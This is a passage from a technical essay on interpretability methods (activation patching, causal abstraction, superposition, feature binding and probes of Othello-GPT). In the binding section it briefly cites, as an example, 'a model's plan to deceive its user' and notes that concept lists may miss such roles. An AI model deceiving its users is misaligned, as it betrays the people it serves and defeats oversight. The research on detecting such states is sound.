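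Their example is a network that copies its input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal, since patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. Patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output to just 1.8.

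This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make the loss worse, but after rescaling, the patching formula gives exactly 5, the full effect. In a network with only one output, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so this example cannot show whether the test is good.

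Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The MLP patch reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the choice, so changing only one should have a limited effect. Both groups accept that the residual stream direction is real, but they disagree about whether an explanation should include pathways that a network has but does not use on ordinary inputs. If the goal is to explain how the network produced a given answer, an unused pathway is not part of the explanation.

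### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives a more exact meaning to the claim that a network uses a variable. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and matches each of its variables to part of the network. The match is good if changing a variable always has the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing the matched part has on the network's output.

Suppose the task is to look at four shapes and say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. A possible algorithm first works out L, whether the left pair matches, then R, whether the right pair matches, and answers yes if L and R are equal. Take these two inputs:

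- Base: circle, square, star, star. L is false and R is true, so the answer is no.
- Source: cross, cross, moon, heart. L is true and R is false, so the answer is no.

If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes L from the source, both L and R are true, so its answer becomes yes. If the researcher has found the part of the network that holds L, copying that part's activations from the source run into the base run should also produce a yes. The network could not get this answer by repeating its output for either input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

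The matched part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues developed a method called distributed alignment search. It transforms the activation with a reversible function φ, swaps some of the transformed numbers, and then reverses the transformation. The original version restricts φ to rotations and trains it by gradient descent to make the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The search in GPT-2 for a direction that carries name position used this method.

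### When every algorithm fits every network

Restricting φ to rotations assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that for any network and any algorithm there is then a φ that makes the two match perfectly, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
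- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. If every activation identifies its input, φ can act like an enormous lookup table. It can find the answer the algorithm would give after each swap and move the network to an activation that produces that answer. The swaps then succeed because of what φ contains. The theorem only shows that such a function exists, and a researcher might not be able to find it by training.

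In practice, Sutter and colleagues found flexible functions easily. In a small network trained to compare two pairs, swaps using rotations worked well in the first layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the network holds L and R early on. With a flexible φ, swaps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they no longer pointed to the early layers. On the task with two names, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they don't meet its last assumption.

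Two results make this problem less serious. The flexible φ failed on test sentences with names that were absent from its training sentences, so testing on new material can expose some false matches. With rotations, accuracy rose during a model's training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument that it makes rotations the right choice.

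*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear functions, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But linear functions can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English language model that records whether the subject is male or female, but that the rest of the model doesn't use. A researcher can then swap "man" for "woman" along a diagonal direction between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number, and get "are" instead of "is". The swap test would falsely indicate that the model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

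This differs from the GPT-2 case because the model always uses the direction for verb number, and only the link to gender is false. The 2026 study found similar false links in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear functions only slightly more flexible than rotations. High swap accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct match.

### Unstated assumptions

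The same evidence can also fit two explanations when the test data doesn't separate them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the Spanish masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to "doctor" or to "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing sentences about female doctors or male nurses could settle this, but more interventions on the same data will not.

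Statisticians use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which evidence supports one particular causal conclusion. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) examined whether interpretability papers state these assumptions. One assumption for activation patching is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. One for probing with ablation is that the ablation removes the whole property.

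None of the ten papers they checked had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Only two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, clearly distinguished the score from the causal conclusion, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

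Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any paper, but both worked only from abstracts and basic details such as titles, where such a section would rarely show up. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

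Lin and Liu propose a rule from econometrics that researchers who make a causal claim should list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. Such a test proved useful in the work on BERT. The claim that BERT uses grammatical relations rests on the assumption that the procedure removed those relations and little else. Random removal tested this assumption, and in the 2025 repetition the assumption failed for the original method but held for the gentler methods.

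## Can facts about single features be added up?

Suppose a researcher can read every feature on a list from a network's activations, and interventions confirm that the network uses each one. The researcher still needs a rule for how the features combine to produce the output. The simplest rule gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. For yes-or-no decisions, the researcher can calculate exactly what this rule leaves out.

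### Writing a decision as a sum

Code each feature as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and the output as +1 for yes and −1 for no. With two features, a and b, every possible decision has the form

f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₁₂ab

There are four possible inputs and four coefficients, so the right coefficients can produce any pattern of outputs. With n features, the sum has one term for every subset S of the features:

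f(x) = Σ c_S · (the product of all xᵢ with i in S)

Squares never appear, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that each function has exactly one such expansion, usually called the Fourier or Walsh expansion.

Each coefficient is the average, over all 2ⁿ inputs, of the output times the corresponding product of features. For a single feature, this is the share of inputs on which the feature and the output agree minus the share on which they differ. Facts about single features therefore give only the single-feature coefficients.

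With 20 features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coefficients. The constant, the 20 single features and the 190 pairs make up only 211 of them. Many of the others may be zero. The squared coefficients of a yes-or-no decision always add up to 1, so the researcher can calculate how much the others contribute in total. If the squares of the 211 known coefficients add up to 0.6, larger combinations account for the other 0.4, but the researcher doesn't know which ones.

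### Majority, AND and parity

The majority of three features is yes when at least two are present. Its expansion is

majority(a, b, c) = (a + b + c)/2 − abc/2

| Features present | (a + b + c)/2 | −abc/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The single-feature terms account for three quarters of the squared total, and their sum always has the right sign. A plain vote among the three features therefore gets every case right, and the last term only adjusts the scores to exactly 1 or −1.

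AND is yes only when both features are present:

AND(a, b) = −1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2

Without the product term, the score is 0.5 when both features are present, −0.5 when one is and −1.5 when neither is. The sign is again always right, but the additive part incorrectly predicts the effect of interventions. It implies that switching on b always raises the output by 1, when it actually raises the output by 2 if a is present and does nothing if a is absent.

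Parity is a harder case. With three features, the output is abc, which is yes when an odd number of them are present, and the expansion has no other term. Each feature agrees with the output on exactly half of the inputs, and so does each product of two, so knowing a and b doesn't help predict the output without c. Every feature in a network could have a perfect probe, and none would correlate with the network's answer. Yet flipping any one feature always flips the output, so an intervention would show that each feature matters on every input.

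A vote can partly reproduce parity because it ends in a threshold, a nonlinear step that introduces an abc term, as the formula for majority shows. The opposite of the majority vote matches parity on six of the eight inputs, but no weighted vote matches it on all eight.

These figures treat all inputs as equally likely, but many features of real text are rare. Suppose each of the three features is independently present on 10% of inputs. The rule "yes if any feature is present" then differs from parity only when exactly two are present, which happens on 2.7% of inputs. An additive rule would be right on 97.3% of inputs and still misdescribe the computation. A researcher would have to test the rare combinations on purpose to find the error.

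### Adding the combination to the list

A natural reply is to treat the combination as one more feature. If p stands for abc, the parity rule becomes f = p, which is additive. A probe may even be able to read such a feature, as probes did for "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'" in LLaMA-2-13B.

Now p needs explaining. A probe for p gives its value, but the network had already combined a, b and c to compute it. A researcher might explain p with features from the previous layer, but those features would then need explaining too. This process ends at the tokens, because a network has a limited number of layers. But the steps can't all be weighted sums, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute parity even with a threshold at the end. At least one step must be nonlinear, and the explanation has to describe it.

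Adding combinations can also make the list much longer than the rule it replaces. Twenty features have over a million possible combinations, but the rule for their parity fits in one sentence, since it only depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even.

### Sums inside a transformer

A transformer's last step is nearly additive, because the network calculates each token's score as a weighted sum of the final residual stream. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the contributions that add up to that stream, then

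score("are") − score("is") = (u_are − u_is)·m₁ + (u_are − u_is)·m₂ + …

where each u contains the output weights for one word. This allows a researcher to list exactly how much each part of the network pushed towards "are".

One complication is that the network normalises the stream, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, before calculating the scores. For a single input, every contribution is divided by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. But removing one contribution changes that number, which rescales all the others.

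The larger problem is that later contributions depend nonlinearly on earlier ones. MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function, and attention blocks determine how much to copy from each token by multiplying parts of two tokens' vectors together.

Suppose two early features each add 0.5 to the score for "are", and a later neuron that is active only when both features are present adds 3, for a total of 4. Removing either feature also switches off the neuron, so the score drops by 3.5. The two separate drops add up to 7, but removing both features lowers the score by only 4. A list of the contributions to the final score (0.5, 0.5 and 3) is correct, but it doesn't show that the neuron's 3 depends on both early features.

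### Many combinations in one layer

Perfect binary probes for two features do not guarantee that a layer can read the features well enough to combine them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that two features can each be perfectly separable by a plane even when no single MLP layer can make their AND separable. The gap between the "yes" and "no" activations may be tiny compared with the variation within each group. They therefore use a stricter definition, which requires a weighted sum of the activations to be within a small error ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and of 0 whenever it is absent. An MLP layer can combine features that meet this definition. A binary probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a feature meets it, because accuracy measures only how often activations fall on the correct side of the plane.

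Hänni and colleagues then asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of m features. If features are coded as 1 and 0, one neuron can handle one pair:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the neuron outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 100 features, this design needs 4,950 neurons, one for each pair. It would be easy to explain, because each neuron could be labelled with its pair.

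If only a few features are present at a time, each neuron can help detect many pairs of features. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A neuron connected to a, b, c and d responds the same to "a and b" as to "a and c", so it cannot identify the pair. A later layer detects "a and b" by averaging all the neurons connected to both a and b. If a and c are present instead, only the few of these neurons that are also connected to c become active, and the average stays low.

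The number of neurons in this design grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly with the square root of m, still far slower than the number of pairs. Both results apply to very large m. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that for a million features the term log⁸ m is about 25 billion, so the theorem doesn't indicate how large a practical network must be. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

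In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on the same task, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at a time. The network learned a different solution, in which every neuron contributes to every AND. Each neuron's input weights take one of two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on the weight they give each input. The table shows the approximate activity of each group, ignoring the other inputs.

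| Group (weights for first and second input) | Neither input present | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1, −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (−0.25, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No group computes AND by itself. Group A is active in all four cases, and groups B1, B2 and C are silent when both inputs are present. The next layer can compute AND only by combining all four groups with the right signs. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different groups. The network used this arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. A label such as "active when the first input is present" could be accurate for many of these neurons and still reveal little about what the layer computes.

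With different readout weights, the same four groups can produce any other rule for two inputs. The first layer hardly needs training for this. Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and got a similar pattern of readout weights, and Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. A successful probe for an AND may therefore detect something that the rest of the network never uses, as Shi and colleagues note.

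How a network shares its neurons also depends on the loss function used in training. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, with too few neurons to give each input its own. Networks trained to minimise squared error handled half of the inputs well and dropped the rest. Minimising the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, led the network to learn all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that this network had 50 neurons and used five to seven of them for each input.

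### Which features belong together

All of these rules assume that the features contain enough information to determine the output, but sometimes they don't. "Red square, blue circle" and "red circle, blue square" both contain the features red, blue, square and circle. In the ±1 code, both scenes are (1, 1, 1, 1), so every function of these features gives both the same output, even if it uses all 16 terms of the expansion. The features don't record which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem.

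Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, review ways in which networks might represent more than an unordered "bag of features". In their example, a "duck" vector plus a "capybara" vector is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or underneath it. One solution is to transform each vector with its own matrix before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top and y the animal underneath. Swapping the animals now changes the result. If A and B are suitable random matrices, "duck on top" and "duck underneath" lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a linear probe can read either one. Attention blocks do something similar when they copy information from another token.

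A sparse autoencoder would probably list the two duck directions as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features". Someone who knew A and B could pair the directions up, but the list alone doesn't show that both are about ducks. The two directions may also affect the output differently, so the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing the network's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible risk, which they had not measured.

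Another solution is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a matrix, r = xyᵀ. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Adding the matrices for "red square" and "blue circle" gives:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

For "red circle" and "blue square", the ones and zeros swap places. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square" gives the square's colour, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second.

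The drawback is that two vectors of length n produce n² numbers. Later designs compress the matrix back to n numbers, which introduces some errors. The number of possible features also grows, from m to m². Wattenberg and Viégas point out that many combinations would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find, even if each part is common. They say the evidence on whether trained networks use tensor products is mixed.

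Some image models seem to encode objects as products of features. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of 18 coloured shapes to DINOv2-Large and probed the single vector that summarises each picture. Knowing which colours and shapes are present still leaves about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they are paired. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of this information. Quadratic probes, which can multiply the vector's entries by each other, recovered 37.9%. The comparison somewhat understates the linear result, because the calculation subtracts the information about single features that a quadratic probe can read. If a linear probe is used for that part too, the reported losses give about 9%.

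Most of the model's binding information, meaning which colour goes with which shape, was outside the summary vector. A probe that could choose among the model's separate vectors for different parts of the picture recovered 94.1%. Listing the features in the summary vector would therefore miss most of what the model represents about these pairings.

Linear probes can do much better with fewer objects. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, is poor at choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, measured accuracies between 0.50 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet in scenes with two objects, linear probes for questions such as "what colour is the cube?" reached at least 0.95 on the image vectors and 0.99 on the text vectors. Both sets of vectors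 contained the information about binding, but CLIP's matching step did not use it. Applying a trained linear transformation to the text vectors improved the matching.

A list of the concepts active in a language model can leave out binding, meaning which concept fills which role, even when the activations contain that information. For example, a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, with the roles reversed. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a method that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream and lists the most active ones. In three models, linear probes on the full residual stream identified almost perfectly who was doing what to whom. Probes restricted to the active word directions performed close to chance, and worse than probes on a random subspace of similar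 size.

Researchers have also built methods that recover the bindings. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combined probes for single concepts with a subspace in which words that belong together have similar vectors. The method recovers that Greg is the nurse from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." It uses the probes to find the names and jobs and the subspace to pair them. It was trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

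In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models use such pairings to answer questions. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Tim loves. The researchers replace the last token's activation with the one from another run. In that run, the second pair is Ann and pie, and the question is what Ann loves. If the copied activation means "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

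They found all three mechanisms in nine models. When one model was given a text with 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where it relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement, and leaving out any of the three made it less accurate.

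## What is left to explain when every probe works?

Nobody can list every feature a language model might need, so researchers who probe one can't know how many they have missed. Board games avoid this problem. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and the state of each square (empty, black or white) and whose turn it is describe a position completely. Researchers have working probes for all 64 squares in Othello-GPT, a small transformer, and have spent several years studying what the probes leave unexplained.

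A game of Othello starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The same disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on each square.

### The board in the activations

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. It predicts the next move from the list of moves so far, and never receives the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

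Memorised games can't explain this result. When Li and colleagues left every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, out of the training data, the model's top prediction was illegal in only 0.02% of cases.

They then trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got only 1.7% to 4.6% wrong in the last five layers, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The network therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

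Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem lay in the labels. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player who moves next. For an occupied square, the relation between the two codes is

colour = owner × turn

where colour is 1 for black and −1 for white, owner is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and turn is 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. This is parity for two features, which explains why only the nonlinear probes succeeded on black and white.

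Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99% accuracy in the middle of the network and 99.6% in later layers, while those for black and white stayed at about 75%.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. After edits that changed a disc's owner, the network averaged 0.10 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the same altered board. Edits that erased a disc averaged 0.02 errors.

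Other work suggests that the network doesn't hold many copies of this code and that the code isn't unique to one network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the two directions that a probe uses for each square after layer 5, then trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing among three states. This test could have missed a nonlinear copy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout.

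### One black box becomes two

Othello-GPT computes the legal next moves from a list of past moves. The probes let us split the question of how it does this into two: how it computes the board from the past moves, and how it computes the legal moves from the board. In the terms of causal abstraction, the edits support the board as an intermediate variable, but the 64 probes don't describe the steps before or after it.

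Othello-GPT can't compute the board by replaying the game one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't simply look up the finished board from the previous move, because attention in each layer reads only what earlier layers have computed. If the network completes the board for move 19 in layer 5, layers 0 to 5 can't use it for move 20.

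*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports linear codes for the board in a transformer with one layer, although the codes were stronger in deeper models. A single layer cannot replay the game step by step, so a successful board probe is compatible with very different ways of computing the board.

Board probes also don't show which rules a network applies. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions of it. In one version, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and the rule for legal moves also differs. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards. Yet directions from a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well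 as directions from that game's own probe. To find out how the network chose between the rules, Chawla and colleagues had to look beyond the board probes, and they found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is in progress.

There are also signs that the network doesn't always rely on the full board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the board probes and the network's output step to every layer, to see where the complete board and the correct legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Edits to the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones for a nearly full board, where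 most empty squares are legal moves.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to other move lists that lead to the same board. The models' guesses followed a board's set of legal next moves more closely than the board itself. This is evidence about how models learn new tasks, not about the mechanism for the original one, but it fits a network that tracks the board mainly to find legal moves.

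### From moves to the board

Researchers understand best how the network detects empty squares. Each move names one square, and a played square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves made so far, which attention can do in one step. Nanda and colleagues found that probes could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% after it. The signal that attention copies for a move on A4 also points almost directly away from the "A4 is empty" direction.

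Ownership is harder because it depends on the order of the moves. In 2024, researchers tried to reverse-engineer this part of Othello-GPT and concluded that the network probably adds up many local rules, each often but not always right. They called this a "bag of heuristics", but could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project, traces one of these rules in detail. A4 is a square on the top edge, and B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it. The rule is:

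If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

This is a sensible guess, because a disc on the edge often traps discs in the column below it. Those discs then belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player who moves next.

One neuron in layer 1 carries out the rule. It receives a positive signal from a layer 0 neuron that activates when A4 is played. Another layer 0 neuron activates if B4 is still empty at that moment, and its signal switches the layer 1 neuron off. Three attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention block, supply information about whether B4 was played earlier.

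In a sample of 50 games, the layer 1 neuron stayed off in exactly the six games in which B4 or C4 was empty when A4 was played. In seven other games it was active even though B4 or C4 belonged to the player who moved next, so it pushed the network's representation of at least one square in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake each time, usually by layer 3 or 4.

The rule also explains only a small part of what happens on a single square. At one move in one game, the network's representation of C4 shifted from undecided to "yours" between layers 0 and 1. The neuron supplied about 37% of that shift, and about 60% of the neuron's activity came from the signal that A4 had been played, so that signal accounted for about 22% of the shift through this neuron. Two other neurons that respond to similar situations contributed another 30%.

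In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found a more general mechanism in the attention blocks. Most attention heads attend to only one player's moves. They seem to copy each square's owner from earlier positions in the game, switching "mine" and "yours" where necessary. Recent moves and moves that flipped the square count for more. The result is a kind of weighted average of the square's recent history, which the MLP blocks then have to update for the latest move.

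To test this, Maar reduced the input of each attention block to a few directions, such as "this square is mine" and "this square has just flipped", and compared the resulting owner of each square with the owner computed from the full input. The two agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on as many as 97% for some layers, moves and squares. With the "flipped" directions alone, they agreed on 76.8%. Maar describes the mechanism as a rough approximation of what attention does.

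Maar next tried to explain how MLP neurons compute which discs to flip. A rule specifies a direction, the number of discs to flip and the square at the far end of the line. Maar assigned neurons to rules according to their average activity over 10,000 games. For each test move, Maar then kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and fixed all the others at their average activity. If the kept neurons compute the flips, the right discs should still flip. In most layers, the flips were no more accurate than when Maar fixed every neuron at its average. The exceptions were later layers, where Maar had kept many neurons.

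Maar regards this as mild evidence that single neurons don't follow interpretable rules, but warns that the test covered only one specific set of rules and that the code might contain a bug. But the A4 neuron follows a real rule and supplied only about a third of the shift on C4, so it would probably fail too if a researcher silenced the neurons that supplied the rest. A failed test of this kind shows that a few neurons are not enough, but those neurons may still follow rules.

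### From the board to legal moves

Once the board is available, the legal moves can be worked out from it. A move is legal if the square is empty and at least one line of opposing discs leads from it to one of the player's own discs. The 2024 project counted 1,036 such patterns on the board and used the F1 score to look for neurons that detect them. The score is 1 if a neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns occurs.

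In layers 4 to 6, neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%. A typical neuron in this group is active for any of several patterns that make the same move legal, so its activity shows that the move is legal but not which pattern makes it legal.

The count of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for moves on the four centre squares, which are never empty, so the share among patterns that can occur is probably somewhat higher.

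A neuron can detect a pattern well without being important for the output. When the researchers ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by only 1.5% on average. In layer 7, ablation raised it by about 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suspect this helps the network spread its predictions evenly, because every legal move is equally likely in random games. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

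Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as "is C4 yours?" or "was A4 just played?". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They also did better than a sparse weighted sum of the same facts, which suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of squares and not to each square separately.

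Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in several layers at once with the predictions of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons, or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute. But the experiment left the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 and all the attention blocks in place, so it doesn't show that the trees could replace the whole network.

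Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, the target. The table compares positions that contained only the target pattern with positions that contained only the other.

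| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of positions | 9.4% of positions |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of positions | 1.5% of positions |

The effect is clearly stronger for the target pattern, and stronger still after excluding the 12 squares next to the centre, where neurons' roles seem to overlap more. But in about 71% of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the network lost every neuron listed for that pattern. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

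They also point out that the trees are likely to miss rules with five or more conditions, features that vary continuously, and computations spread over groups of neurons or attention heads. The limit on conditions matters in Othello, where a move that traps three discs has five conditions: one empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. By this count, over 400 of the 1,036 patterns are too long for a single path through a tree with four questions, although a shorter path may still be a good approximation.

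One of Maar's findings suggests that a complete list of rule neurons would also leave out how their results reach the output. Maar replaced the residual stream in the last layer with the sum of two parts, the stream after layer 0 and the output of the last attention block. The top prediction was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. The last layer can therefore almost always produce a legal top prediction without the direct contributions of layers 1 to 6, as long as their results reach it through attention. The board probes and the pattern neurons provided no evidence of this route.

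Othello-GPT also makes illegal moves more often than its top predictions suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had it play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. It made an illegal move in 11.5% of the games, or roughly one in every 500 moves. In the same study, a linear probe read 99.4% of the board's squares correctly. A network can thus make illegal moves at a small but steady rate even when probes read the board accurately.

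Cao and colleagues also trained a linear probe that classified the move just played as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy. Another probe distinguished legal moves from three kinds of violation (playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make) with 78% accuracy. They then tried to detect violations without labels by measuring how far the activations moved between one turn and the next. This measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 75% of the time when they calculated it from the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

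A probe for legality, like a probe for parity, gives the result of a computation but not the steps. Cao and colleagues make no causal claims and leave interventions to later work.

### One algorithm run in parallel

A long list of local rules and a short algorithm can describe the same computation. Suppose a short program finds legal moves by looping over every square and every direction. Running it involves a long series of small checks. If a parallel machine performs all the checks at once, an observer who can't see the program will find hundreds of detectors with no obvious connection between them.

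Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple operations that accept inputs of only one size. A task such as addition therefore needs a separate circuit for each length of number. If these circuits need not share a method, they can even "solve" some problems that no program can, because the right answer for each size can be built in. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, a list of heuristics in a network might count as one algorithm if a short description generates the whole list.

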